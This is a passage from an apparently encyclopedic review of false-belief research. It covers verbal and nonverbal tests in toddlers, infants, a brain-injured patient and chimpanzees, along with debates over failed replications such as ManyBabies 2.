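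These failures support Bloom and German's point that three-year-olds' trouble with Sally-Anne may not be specific to beliefs. But the shared difficulty need not be self-control. Children may work out what Sally believes by imagining how things would be if Anne had left the marble alone, in which case that imagining isn't an extra demand of the test. Perner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Robinson and Beck in which counterfactual questions were no easier when children didn't know where the object had gone, although they should have been easier if the only problem was resisting the true answer.

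### Setting one's own view aside

A patient known as WBA, who had damage to the right side of his frontal lobes, provides more direct evidence that suppressing one's own view is separate from working out someone else's. In 2005, Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and colleagues reported testing him with two kinds of film.

In one kind of test, WBA saw where an object was, then saw a man move it without a woman's knowledge. Asked where she would look, he usually chose the real location, as a three-year-old would. In the other kind, he didn't know which of two boxes held the object. The woman looked inside both boxes and went away, and the man swapped them. She came back and marked the box that she thought held the object. WBA did well at finding it, which required him to realise that she was mistaken and choose the other box.

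WBA could evidently reason that someone had a false belief when he did not have to suppress his own knowledge. So a person can understand false belief and still fail a test like Sally-Anne, as the expression account requires. But WBA was an adult who had presumably understood beliefs for decades before his injury, so his case does not show that three-year-olds fail for the same reason.

Healthy adults have slight difficulty of the same kind. In an experiment by Birch and Bloom, adults underestimated how likely a mistaken person was to search in the wrong place. Apperly and colleagues, who review the experiment, conclude that executive function remains part of adults' mindreading ability.

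That conclusion complicates the case against verbal tests. If people had to set aside their own knowledge only to answer the experimenter, this would be an auxiliary demand, and a test without a question would remove it. But if attributing any belief one knows to be false requires it, an infant watching Sally in silence has to do it too. Anyone who thinks infants attribute false beliefs must then explain how infants do so with so little self-control. WBA's success with the second kind of film suggests one approach, which is to test infants in situations where they don't know the truth either.

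### Easier questions for toddlers

Setoh and colleagues think that even a test with a weak pull towards the wrong answer is too hard for toddlers, because they have to represent the false belief, suppress a response and answer a question at the same time. They therefore made the last two easier. Children of about two and a half heard a picture-book story in which Emma puts her apple in one of two containers and goes out to play. Her brother Ethan finds the apple and takes it away, so the children don't know where it is. During the story the experimenter also asked two practice questions. In one, the children saw an apple and a banana and had to answer "Where is Emma's apple?" by pointing. At the end they saw the two containers and were asked "Where will Emma look for her apple?"

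| Version of the story | Chose the container where Emma left the apple |
|---|---|
| Apple taken away; two practice questions with two pictures each | 25 of 32 |
| Apple taken away; two practice questions with one picture each | 19 of 32 |
| Apple taken away; one practice question | 19 of 32 |
| Apple taken away; no practice questions | 9 of 16 |
| Apple moved to the other container; two practice questions with two pictures each | 7 of 32 |

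The toddlers did better than chance in the first version and worse than chance in the last. In the versions in between, the groups as a whole did not differ from chance, although 13 of the 16 older toddlers in the second version succeeded. Setoh and colleagues conclude that toddlers understand false beliefs and that the demands of the usual test hide this.

In *Can processing demands explain toddlers’ performance in false-belief tasks?*, Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017) argued that the last version could not have counted against the theory, because Setoh and colleagues could also have taken chance performance or success as a sign that practice helps. They also suggested that questions such as "Where is Emma's apple?" might have prompted toddlers to point to the last place the apple was.

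The second objection, that toddlers just point to the last place they knew the apple to be, fits the results well. When Ethan took the apple away, that place was the container where Emma had left it, and 25 of 32 toddlers pointed there. When he moved the apple to the other container, that container became the last known place, and again 25 of 32 pointed to it. A toddler with this habit would produce both results without thinking about Emma. A version in which Emma watches Ethan take the apple away would help to test this, because a toddler with the habit should still point to the container he took it from.

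Another team, in Germany, replicated the basic result. They gave the first version to 58 children aged 33 months, and 74% answered correctly. But when they gave the same children a different false-belief test, on which other children under three had done well, only 5% showed full competence and another 15% partial competence. If the apple story reveals an understanding of false belief, children who have that understanding can easily fail to show it, even on another test meant for young children.

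In *The COVID-19 pandemic and social cognitive outcomes in early childhood*, Scott, Nguyentran and Sullivan (2024) gave the apple story to older children in California. Those tested before the pandemic were on average more than four and a half years old, and 79% passed, almost exactly the toddlers' score. If the toddlers' remaining errors came from the story's demands on memory and self-control, children two years older should have done better. The samples differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to doubt that the test measures the same thing at both ages.

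### Letting the child finish the story

In 2013, Rubio-Fernández and Geurts devised an acting-out test with Duplo toys that lowers the demands in a different way. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* (Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues, 2019) explains how it differs from the usual test. A toy girl puts her bananas in one of two boxes and steps aside, facing away. The experimenter moves the bananas to the other box. When the girl returns, nobody mentions the bananas or says what she wants. The experimenter just invites the child to take the figure and show what happens next.

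In the original study, 80% of three-year-olds moved the girl to the empty box, where she had left her bananas, but only about 22% answered a standard false-belief question correctly. Far fewer children passed when the experimenter mentioned the bananas or the girl's wish for them, as we would expect if children usually fail because they attend to the bananas' real location.

But a child who doesn't know what the girl wants might send her to the empty box for some other reason, such as to put something in it. Priewasser and colleagues therefore gave 73 children aged between 32 and 51 months a true-belief version too, in which the girl watched the bananas move. They found:

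- 58% chose correctly in the false-belief Duplo test;
- 62% chose correctly in the true-belief Duplo test;
- 41% answered the standard false-belief question correctly.

None of these scores differed reliably from chance. The Duplo percentages leave out the children who didn't move the figure to either box, over a third in each version. Some said they didn't know what to do, and others took the girl for a walk. Scores on the false-belief Duplo test and the standard test correlated at 0.39, so the Duplo test seems to measure some of the same ability, but there was no sign that it does so at a younger age.

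Another German team ran two experiments with 191 children and found that four-year-olds did better than chance but three-year-olds did not. Rubio-Fernández (2018), in *Trying to discredit the Duplo task with a partial replication*, complained that the team had presented a partial success as a failure. She had some grounds, since Priewasser and colleagues report that correct answers were about 20% more frequent on the Duplo test than on the standard one. Without a true-belief version, though, the experiments could not show whether the difference came from understanding or from more guessing.

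*Reliability and generalizability of an acted-out false belief task in 3-year-olds* reports another replication, which included this control. Three-year-olds chose at chance in the false-belief Duplo test and did no better than on the standard one. Nearly all of them passed the true-belief Duplo test, so these children did understand that the girl wanted her bananas, and uncertainty about the story can't explain their failure when she was mistaken. Together, the replications give little support to the claim that most three-year-olds pass once they can act out their answer.

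### Language and self-control in the same children

Language and executive function develop together, and children need some of both to take a test of either. To play a card-sorting game that tests executive function, for example, a child has to understand the rules. Researchers who measure only one of the two may therefore attribute the other's effects to it.

The de Villierses' study of 258 preschoolers measured both at the beginning and end of a school year. To test inhibition, an experimenter told the children to obey a nice bird puppet and ignore a naughty dragon. De Villiers and de Villiers then calculated how much each ability added to the prediction of false-belief scores at the end of the year, after allowing for age, sex, the curriculum and earlier false-belief scores:

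| When the children took the language and inhibition tests | Inhibition added | Language added |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the year | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| End of the year | 0.9% | 12.7% |

The researchers entered inhibition into the calculation before language, so inhibition was credited with anything the two shared. Language still added more, but the researchers used three language tests and only one inhibition test, on which most children scored nearly perfectly by the end of the year. A second inhibition test hardly correlated with the first, so neither can serve as a measure of self-control in general. The complement test also resembles a false-belief test, which may have increased the share credited to language.

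The de Villierses suggest that children need language to represent the two versions of events and inhibition to choose between them. Their results with orally educated deaf children fit this idea. These children did poorly on low-verbal false-belief tests, even though they did as well as hearing children on tests of executive function.

Li and Leung gave 159 Mandarin-speaking children, aged about four to seven and a half, several tests of executive function and false-belief understanding. Executive function predicted scores on ordinary false-belief tests when the researchers controlled only for age, but not when they also controlled for language. Language still predicted the scores when they controlled for executive function. Executive function did independently predict scores on harder questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, perhaps because the stories for these questions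 are longer, with more characters and more to remember.

However, the children in this study were nearly six on average, an age at which most children pass the ordinary tests. Inhibition might matter more at three. Studies of younger children have had conflicting results. Li and Leung cite one in which verbal ability no longer predicted the false-belief scores of three- and four-year-olds after the researchers controlled for the ability to switch between rules.

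The Californian study's data bear on this question, although it was not designed to settle it. Scott and colleagues tested 41 children before the pandemic and 55 after the lockdowns, all aged between about three and a half and five and a half. Scores on two inhibition tests were not significantly related to scores on the standard false-belief tests. Children from poorer and less educated families did worse on false belief after the lockdowns than similar children had before, although the two groups did not differ significantly in language or inhibition. Scott and colleagues suspect that the later group had played less with other children and heard less talk about what people think and feel. The groups were small and may have differed in unmeasured ways, but the drop is hard to explain if false-belief scores depend only on children's language and self-control.

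## Nonverbal tests for infants and how well their results repeat

In nonverbal false-belief tests, researchers infer what an infant expects from where and how long she looks, how she tries to help or how her brain responds. The infant doesn't have to work out what an experimenter is asking or choose between two answers. If infants pass these tests, three-year-olds' wrong answers to spoken questions are weak evidence that young children cannot attribute false beliefs.

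From 2005 onwards, infants seemed to pass a series of nonverbal false-belief tests. Other laboratories then repeated the experiments, usually with more children, and often got different results. How well a finding has replicated depends partly on the method, and also on whether infants must track a false belief to pass or only notice that someone is unaware of something.

### Looking longer at a surprising event

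Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In the violation-of-expectation method, an experimenter shows different endings to a scene and infers that infants expected the one they look at for less time. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used this method to give 56 infants a version of the Sally-Anne test that asks no question. An actor hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then reached into that box, which showed the infants that she wanted the toy. Doors closed in front of her, and the toy slid across the stage into a yellow box. When the doors opened, she reached into one of the boxes and kept her hand there while the experimenters timed how long the infant looked.

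Infants looked longer when the woman reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green box, where she had left it. They apparently expected her to act on a false belief. A preference for one box cannot explain this, because the pattern reversed when she had watched the toy move, and also when she saw the toy go into the yellow box but missed its return to the green one. The result began a debate about how much 15-month-olds understand, because infants might make the same predictions from something weaker than a belief, as *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* notes.

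Ágnes Kovács and colleagues reported in 2010 that someone else's belief can affect even seven-month-olds. In their films, a ball rolled behind a screen while a cartoon figure watched, and sometimes rolled away after the figure had left. The screen then dropped, showing no ball. Infants looked longer if the figure had reason to think the ball was there, even though the infants had seen it leave. The figure didn't search for anything, so the infants had no action to predict. The result suggests an altercentric bias, meaning that the figure's belief influenced what the infants themselves expected to see.

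Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, built two tests on Onishi and Baillargeon's design, using a toy tomato and infants of 17 to 20 months. In the first, a curtain hid the actor while the tomato moved by itself. Onishi and Baillargeon advised them to use solid doors, so that the actor clearly couldn't see, and to have a second person move the toy. Otherwise infants might think the actor knew that it could move on its own. Powell and colleagues made both changes for the second test. The average looking times were:

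| | Infants | She reached where she had left the toy | She reached where the toy was |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 43 | 21.0 seconds | 18.3 seconds |
| Second test | 79 | 18.1 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

If infants expected the actor to act on her false belief, they should have looked longer when she reached to where the toy actually was. In both samples they looked slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even the smaller sample gave a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

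Powell and colleagues suggest that the infants realised the actor was unaware of the move and so had no expectation about where she would reach, as Martin and Santos's theory of awareness relations predicts. But the tests had no version in which the actor watched the toy move, so the results would look the same if the infants had lost track of the events. The tests also weren't exact repetitions. For example, each infant saw both endings, whereas Onishi and Baillargeon had shown each infant only one. The failures are good evidence that the effect isn't as large and general as it first seemed, but they don't show that the original infants had no expectation.

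### Looking before the person acts

In an anticipatory-looking test, researchers record where a child looks just before someone acts, to find out what the child predicts. *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues, 2022) describes how Clements and Perner first did this in 1994. They acted out a story like Maxi's, prompted the children to anticipate what the character would do and watched their eyes before asking the usual question. From the age of two years and eleven months, children reliably looked at the object's old location if the character had missed the move, and at its new one if he had seen it. Yet the same children answered incorrectly when asked where a mistaken character would look.

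These children still had to follow a story. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra used films instead, which Kampis, Kármán and colleagues describe in detail in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). In two practice films, a woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a box, and watches a bear puppet put a ball in one of the boxes. The windows light up, a sound plays, and a moment later she reaches through the window above the ball. The ball goes in a different box in each film. The experimenters analysed the test film only for toddlers who had looked at the correct window in the second practice film before the woman reached, because the others might not be predicting anything.

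In the test film the woman turns away at some point, the puppet removes the ball altogether, and the film freezes after the light and sound. There were two versions:

- **FB1.** The woman sees the puppet move the ball from the left box to the right one, and then turns away. She should expect to find the ball on the right, which was the last place it was.
- **FB2.** The woman turns away after the puppet has put the ball in the left box, and misses the move to the right. She should expect to find it on the left, which was the first place it was.

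A toddler who just looks at the ball's last location would pass FB1 and fail FB2, while one who looks at its first location would fail FB1 and pass FB2. Only success in both versions suggests that toddlers took the woman's belief into account. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 toddlers of about 25 months and kept 20 in the sample, ten for each version. Most of the 20 looked first at the correct side, and the study became one of the most influential pieces of evidence for early belief attribution. Researchers later adapted the method for autistic children and adults, for the deaf infants described earlier, and for apes and monkeys.

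Kampis and colleagues, who included Southgate and Csibra, repeated the experiment with 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest, using almost exactly the original films. They excluded toddlers who looked away at important moments or whose sessions went wrong, which left 90. Only 49 of these (54%) looked at the correct side in the second practice film, in which the woman knew where the ball was. Of those 49, 22 looked first at the correct side in the test film (15 of 31 in FB1 and 7 of 18 in FB2), about as many as would be expected by chance.

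The practice result casts doubt on the original study too. In that study, 20 of 31 toddlers looked at the correct window in the second practice film, and a group of 31 guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in thirteen. The experimenters assumed that these 20 toddlers were predicting the woman's action, but many may have been looking around or reacting to the lights. Kampis and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, conclude that the original effect "is not reliable and should not be used as evidence" for false-belief attribution at this age.

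Kampis and colleagues also warn against concluding that toddlers have failed a false-belief test if they don't look ahead even when the woman knows where the ball is. The films never got those toddlers to make a prediction that could be measured. They cite an experiment by Wang and Leslie in which young children and adults looked at the correct place when someone had removed the object from the scene, but not when it had moved to another box. The adults presumably knew what a mistaken person would do, so where they looked evidently didn't always reflect what they knew.

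Showing each child many films can reduce the effect of stray glances. In 2017, Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues showed children six films of each version of a scene in which an animal searched for a mouse. Three- and four-year-olds both looked at the correct place 54% of the time, slightly but reliably more than chance. Kaltefleiter and colleagues repeated the test with 185 children, of whom 173 took it at 27 months, 142 at 36 months and 71 at 52 months. Only 62 took it at all three ages.

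On the two versions combined, the children did no better than chance at any age. They did better than chance on FB1 and worse than chance on FB2, as they would if they tended to look at the mouse's last location. Their scores did not improve between two and four, when children start to pass verbal tests, and were unrelated to their language skills. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* describes a similar imbalance in experiments by Louisa Kulke and colleagues, who in one study reproduced the FB1 result at every age tested but the FB2 result only in young adults.

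Another possible reason for the different results on the two versions is that FB2 requires children to remember more events after the woman turns away. But toddlers' answers to the apple story also fitted a preference for an object's last known place. Researchers who use only FB1 therefore cannot tell whether children are tracking beliefs or following this preference.

### Helping, pointing and choosing

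How a toddler helps someone shows what she thinks that person wants, which may depend on what the person knows. In an experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues (2009), toddlers of 16, 18 and 24 months first learned how to unlock two boxes. An adult then put a toy in one of the boxes and left. A second adult moved the toy to the other box and locked both. The first adult came back, tugged at the box where she had left the toy and looked puzzled.

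If the adult hadn't seen the toy being moved to the other box, toddlers tended to open that box and get her the toy. If she had seen it, they tended to open the box she was tugging at, presumably because she knew the toy wasn't there and wanted something else from it. Powell and colleagues repeated the first condition with 94 infants aged 17 to 20 months, and 59 (63%) went to the box with the toy. *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) judges from this and other attempts that the result is at least partly replicable.

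It may not show that toddlers understand false beliefs, because a toddler could infer that the adult was looking for the toy from her not knowing where it was, without working out that she thought it was in the first box. Beate Priewasser and colleagues tested this by adding a third box that had always been empty. The adult had never put the toy in this box, so when she tugged at it, she could not have been acting on a false belief that the toy was inside. Toddlers still opened the box with the toy, perhaps because they assumed that she wanted the toy whichever box she tugged at.

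In a test by Birgit Knudsen and Ulf Liszkowski (2012), toddlers could warn an adult before she made a mistake. Powell and colleagues repeated it with 16 two-year-olds and 16 three-year-olds. A man put a toy in the container at one end of a row and left. A woman then moved it to the container at the other end, and in some trials he leaned through the door to watch. He then came back, said he wanted to play with the toy and took thirty seconds to reach the table. The table below gives the average number of times per trial that children pointed to the new location or told him about it.

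| | He missed the move | He saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 2.16 | 0.97 |
| Three-year-olds | 1.53 | 0.72 |

Both age groups gave the man significantly more information when he needed it. The samples were small, and the three-year-olds were not reliably more likely to help him at least once when he needed it than when he didn't. Still, like O'Neill's hiding game, the test suggests that two-year-olds track knowledge and ignorance, though not necessarily belief, because a child can tell the man where the toy has gone without knowing where he thinks it is.

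Another interactive test is harder to pass by tracking ignorance alone. In 2010 Southgate and colleagues had an experimenter put two unfamiliar objects in separate boxes and leave. A second experimenter swapped them. The first experimenter then came back, pointed to one of the boxes and asked for what was in it, calling it a "Sefo" in some versions. If she had missed the swap, she must have meant the object now in the other box. The 17-month-olds mostly brought her that object, but if she had seen the swap, they brought the one in the box she pointed to.

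Wenzel and colleagues repeated this in two laboratories with 48 infants of the same age. The infants went to the box the experimenter pointed to in 15 of 24 cases when she had missed the swap and 16 of 24 when she had seen it. Two more trials, with feedback after each, didn't help. Nearly half the infants had struggled with the practice trials, but those who met the original standard for practice did no better in the test.

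Wenzel and colleagues then wondered whether the request puzzled children because the experimenter could easily have fetched the object herself. They put a table in her way and tested 40 two-year-olds. The table made no difference, and in every version at least 90% of the children chose the box she pointed to, whatever she had seen. Older children seem to treat pointing as an instruction, which may hide some understanding of her mistake. Ildikó Király and colleagues had more favourable results. In their study, three-year-olds took account of what the experimenter had seen, but the evidence for 18-month-olds was mixed, even though they had two attempts.

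Some experimenters have asked children to act on a prediction. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* describes a test in which children moved a mat to where they expected a character to arrive. More children chose correctly in both the false-belief and true-belief stories than got both wrong. But 24 of 47 moved the mat towards the object's real location both times, so acting on their prediction did not stop most of them from going by where the object really was.

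A newer experiment doesn't require the child to help or predict. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers two characters who each opened a box for a third character who wanted a toy. When the two had seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. When they had missed the change, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where that toy used to be, even though the third character didn't get it. Toddlers who recognised only that both helpers were ignorant would have no reason to prefer the one who chose the old location. This is some of the better evidence that toddlers can use the content of a false belief, but it needs the same repeated testing as the older findings.

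### Whether the tests agree with one another

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, so psychologists also check its convergent validity, or how well it agrees with other tests of the same ability. If looking ahead, looking longer and helping all depend on an infant's grasp of false belief, infants who do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, tested 66 two-year-olds with four measures: anticipatory looks, looking times, pupil size (pupils widen at surprising events) and a communicative task. Neither the anticipatory looks nor the communicative task reproduced the earlier findings. Kaltefleiter and colleagues cite this study and another as evidence that infants' scores often don't correlate across methods, or even across different ways of scoring their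 gaze.

Powell and colleagues gave many of the same infants both the helping test and a looking-time test. There was a hint of a relationship between the results in the first sample, but not in the second, larger one. De Villiers and de Villiers note that researchers who find no connection between looking and helping use this to argue against the idea that one abstract understanding of mental states underlies both.

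Long-term studies are more encouraging, but their results are inconsistent. In one, children's anticipatory looks at 18 months were related to their answers on verbal false-belief tests at four, and later checks found a link up to nearly age six. In 2020, Diane Poulin-Dubois and colleagues found no such relationship.

Defenders of the verbal tests point out that the evidence from those tests doesn't have these problems. Dörrenberg and colleagues describe the findings as highly replicable, with good convergent validity. Wenzel and colleagues add that children begin to pass verbal tests with very different stories at about the same time, which they take as a sign of a deep conceptual change. On this view, it would be a mistake to discard the verbal tests because children seem to do better on less dependable ones.

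The contrast is real, but the verbal tests may agree partly because they share demands. A child whose language improves should get better at both the Sally-Anne and the Smarties test. It is also easier to find agreement between tests that give steady scores. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

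where reliability is roughly how well children's scores agree when they take the same test twice. Most infant tests have a single trial, and an infant may look left because of a noise. Suppose that two such tests measure exactly the same ability, so that the true correlation is 1, but each has a reliability of only 0.2. The expected correlation between them is then 0.2, and a study of 66 toddlers would fail to detect it nearly two times out of three.

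So missing correlations are weak evidence that infants don't understand belief. But a test with such low reliability is also nearly useless for finding out what any particular infant understands. At best it can provide an average for a large group, and the original groups were small.

### How much the failed replications count

By 2018 Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy had collected 65 published and unpublished studies that used nonverbal tests with infants, children or adults. Failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes for every method, though this count did not weight studies by effect size. A meta-analysis by Pamela Barone and colleagues (2019), which Kaltefleiter and colleagues summarise, found better performance with violation of expectation than with anticipatory looking or interactive tests. It also found that most positive results came from early studies with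 few infants. We would expect this if small studies were easier to publish when they happened to succeed.

In 2018, Renée Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate, who had each led one of the founding experiments, responded to a series of failed replications. They examined the methods of the individual replications and questioned whether some of the anticipatory-looking films prompted children to predict anything. If the films did not, a failure would be uninformative. Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018), writing with colleagues who had run several of the replications, objected that the commentary seemed at points to treat the new results as false negatives just because positive ones had come first. They wrote that the earlier results were "by no means more valid".

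Each side has a point about a different experiment. Powell and colleagues changed Onishi and Baillargeon's procedure, so the original finding may still hold. The two-laboratory repetition of Southgate's experiment casts strong doubt on the original result, because it used the original films and had two of the original authors on the team. If a film doesn't reliably get toddlers to make predictions, that counts against the early successes with it as well as the later failures.

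Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy considered it an open question whether infants have a full theory of mind and thought further explanations after the fact would not settle it. They called for a large study that researchers on both sides would design together.

### ManyBabies 2

The resulting consortium, ManyBabies 2, includes Baillargeon, Southgate, Perner, Rakoczy and many others who disagree about infant mindreading. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, and *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript. The consortium started with a simpler question than false belief, asking whether anticipatory looks could show that people distinguish an agent that knows where something is from one that doesn't.

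The researchers made new cartoons to hold toddlers' attention better than the old films:

1. A bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, leaves by one of its two exits and hides in a box there.
2. The bear goes into the tunnel after it. For four seconds the bear is out of sight, and the eye tracker records how long the viewer looks at each exit.
3. In four practice films, the bear has watched the mouse hide and comes out on the correct side.
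4. In the test films, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the *knowledge* film the bear watches this move. In the *ignorance* film the bear turns away before the mouse leaves the tunnel, and returns when it is already in the second box.

In the ignorance film, the bear sees the mouse go into the tunnel but does not know which side the mouse chose, so it has no false belief. A viewer who keeps track of this should look towards the mouse less than in the knowledge film.

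Laboratories around the world tested 809 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 803 adults, and kept the data of 521 toddlers and 703 adults. The practice films worked. Just before the test, toddlers spent about 62% of their time on the two exits looking at the correct one, and adults about 76%. In the first test film that each person saw, the estimated shares of looking at the exit on the mouse's side were:

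| | The bear knew where the mouse was | The bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults clearly distinguished the two films, both in looking time and in where they looked first. Toddlers looked at the mouse's side in both films, and did so more when the bear was ignorant, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The evidence for this reversed difference was strong for looking time but weak for first looks.

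Older toddlers did not do noticeably better than younger ones, and neither did those who had looked ahead correctly in the practice films. Schuwerk and colleagues therefore consider several other explanations:

- **Attention.** While the mouse changed boxes, adults glanced between it and the bear about twice as often as toddlers did. Toddlers mostly watched the mouse and may have missed what the bear could see.
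- **Memory.** The bear was away for longer in the ignorance film, and toddlers may have forgotten the mouse's first hiding place by the time it returned.
- **Understanding the absence.** The bear's back remained visible in the ignorance film, and toddlers may not have realised that it couldn't see.
- **Boredom.** The knowledge film resembled the four practice films, so toddlers may have begun to lose interest in it.
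- **A richer interpretation.** Toddlers may have thought that the mouse knew the bear was lost and would signal to it to keep the game going. They would then look at the mouse's side *because* they understood the bear's ignorance.

The difference in glances gives the first explanation some support. The last explanation has no direct support, but it shows how hard it can be to interpret where a toddler looks. If she can look towards the mouse either because she ignores what the bear knows or because she has thought about it carefully, the test needs another measure to tell which. The consortium has begun a follow-up that measures pupil size, and the researchers also suggest using simpler films, such as ones in which something blocks the bear's view.

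Schuwerk and colleagues conclude that later studies can build on the adult result, but that the toddler result may reflect either a lack of ability or the difficulty of the films. Other evidence points to the films. Two-year-olds in several laboratories have told or shown people things those people had missed, so it would be surprising if toddlers of nearly the same age couldn't track ignorance at all. If they can, anticipatory looking with these films failed to detect one of the best-supported abilities in early mindreading. Until the method can detect that ability, failure on a false-belief version would be weak evidence of what toddlers understand.

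The adult result also creates a problem for the planned false-belief test. When the bear didn't know where the mouse was, adults favoured the empty side, as though they expected an ignorant bear to go wrong. Fabricius attributes the same shortcut to children who pass the Sally-Anne test. Researchers would need a third location, or a comparison with the ignorance film, to distinguish this shortcut from attributing a false belief.

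### Measuring the brain

Brain measures don't require an infant to move her eyes to the right place at the right moment. In 2015, Dora Kampis and colleagues recorded electrical activity through the scalps of eight-month-olds. They looked for a fast rhythm over the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, that appears when infants keep a hidden object in mind. The rhythm appeared when a screen hid an object from the infant. It also appeared when the infant could still see the object but another person couldn't, and when the object had disappeared but the person falsely believed it was still there.

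This suggests that infants track objects for other people using some of the same processes they use for themselves. But the rhythm indicates only that an infant has the object in mind, not whether she takes it to be part of the other person's view or has let that view affect her own. The second possibility is serious at this age, because *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* reports that another person's belief can distort nine-month-olds' memory of where an object is.

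Daniel Hyde and colleagues (2018) used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of seven-month-olds' brains. They were interested in the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that responds strongly when adults think about other people's beliefs. In two experiments, this region responded more when a person in a film was wrong about where an object was than when she was right. The other temporal and frontal regions they measured showed no such difference.

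The response is more interesting than a difference in looking time alone because it occurs in a region that also responds when adults think about beliefs. This link isn't conclusive, since in adults the region also responds when something unexpected redirects their attention. A stronger response to a mistaken person also doesn't show that the infant knows what the person believes. To show that, the infant's brain would have to respond differently depending on which of two boxes the person thought held the object, even when she was equally mistaken in both cases.

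## Nonverbal tests for apes, monkeys and other animals

Infants can take the Sally-Anne test once they learn to talk, but researchers can't ask monkeys or most apes where Sally will look. They instead study mindreading in other species by observing what the animals choose, where they look and whom they help. Apes failed the first false-belief experiments, even though they didn't have to understand a question.

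### A false-belief test without words

Call and Tomasello (1999), in *A nonverbal false belief task*, played the same finding game with 28 children aged four and five and with seven chimpanzees and orangutans. The crucial trials went like this:

1. One adult, the hider, puts a reward in one of two identical containers. The participant can't see which, but a second adult, the communicator, can.
2. The communicator leaves, and the hider makes the containers change places.
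3. The communicator comes back and puts a marker on the container that now stands where she saw the reward go.
4. The participant chooses a container.

The communicator is mistaken, so the reward is in the container without the marker. *A New Change-of-Contents False Belief Test* (Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) reports that five-year-olds chose that container, but four-year-olds and apes did not. Children who passed also tended to pass a spoken version of the game.

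The children's results support the defenders of verbal tests. If four-year-olds failed mainly because they didn't understand the question, they should have done clearly better on the nonverbal test, and they did not.

The apes' failure is harder to interpret, because the game requires more than understanding false beliefs. An ape has to realise that a person is trying to tell it where the food is, which chimpanzees find difficult. It also has to keep track of containers whose contents it has never seen, and then go against a marker that has been right until now. But the ape doesn't know where the reward is, so it has no such knowledge to set aside. The same was true of the films that the brain-damaged patient WBA understood well.

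All the groups did well when the communicator had watched the containers change places and so marked the right one. But an ape that always follows the marker would also do well on these trials, and would fail when the communicator was wrong. Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?*, suggest that this is why apes scored significantly worse than chance on those trials. In a similar game by O'Connell and Dunbar, four chimpanzees did the opposite, passing when the communicator was mistaken and failing when she wasn't, which is no better evidence that they understood her beliefs.

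### Competing for food

Earlier experiments had suggested that chimpanzees don't understand seeing. *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008) describes one in which young chimpanzees begged for food from a man with a bucket on his head. In another, two people pointed to different hiding places, and chimpanzees followed both equally often, although only one person had seen where the food went.

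In both experiments, the chimpanzees depended on people to help them. Chimpanzees normally compete for food and may not expect anyone to tell them where it is. A chimpanzee could therefore ignore a helpful hint even if it knew what the person had seen. Brian Hare and his colleagues reasoned that chimpanzees would be more likely to use what they know about others when competing with one another.

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) let a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. The dominant animal took almost everything it could see and reach, but the subordinate often got a piece that only it could see, such as one behind a barrier. Hare and colleagues (2006) point out that subordinates preferred the food out of the dominant's sight even when they had to choose before seeing the dominant do anything,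 which counts against the explanation that they simply avoided whatever the dominant was heading for.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli failed to replicate the finding in 2002, which Kaminski and colleagues attribute to a testing area that was too small. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007), Braeuer, Call and Tomasello reproduced the original result with new chimpanzees and found that the space in which the animals compete is critical. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so the replication was not independent, but it gives a tested reason for the earlier failure.

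Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, used a similar arrangement to test whether chimpanzees also track what a rival has seen earlier. An experimenter put one piece of food behind one of two barriers, on the subordinate's side. The dominant's door was sometimes open during the hiding, and the subordinate could see whether it was. The dominant could never see the food at the moment of choice, and the subordinate got a slight head start. Subordinates tended to go for the food if the dominant had missed the hiding and to stay away if it had watched. An animal that tracked only current lines of sight would have behaved the same way in both cases.

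The experimenters tested whether subordinates treat any food that a dominant has looked at as forbidden. They let both animals watch the food being hidden, then moved it behind the other barrier. Subordinates took the food if only they had seen the move, even though the dominant had looked at the same piece earlier.

In that last test the dominant had a false belief about where the food was. A subordinate that understood this could expect the dominant to run to the wrong barrier, and should have been bolder than when the dominant knew nothing. But subordinates behaved the same way towards misinformed and uninformed rivals.

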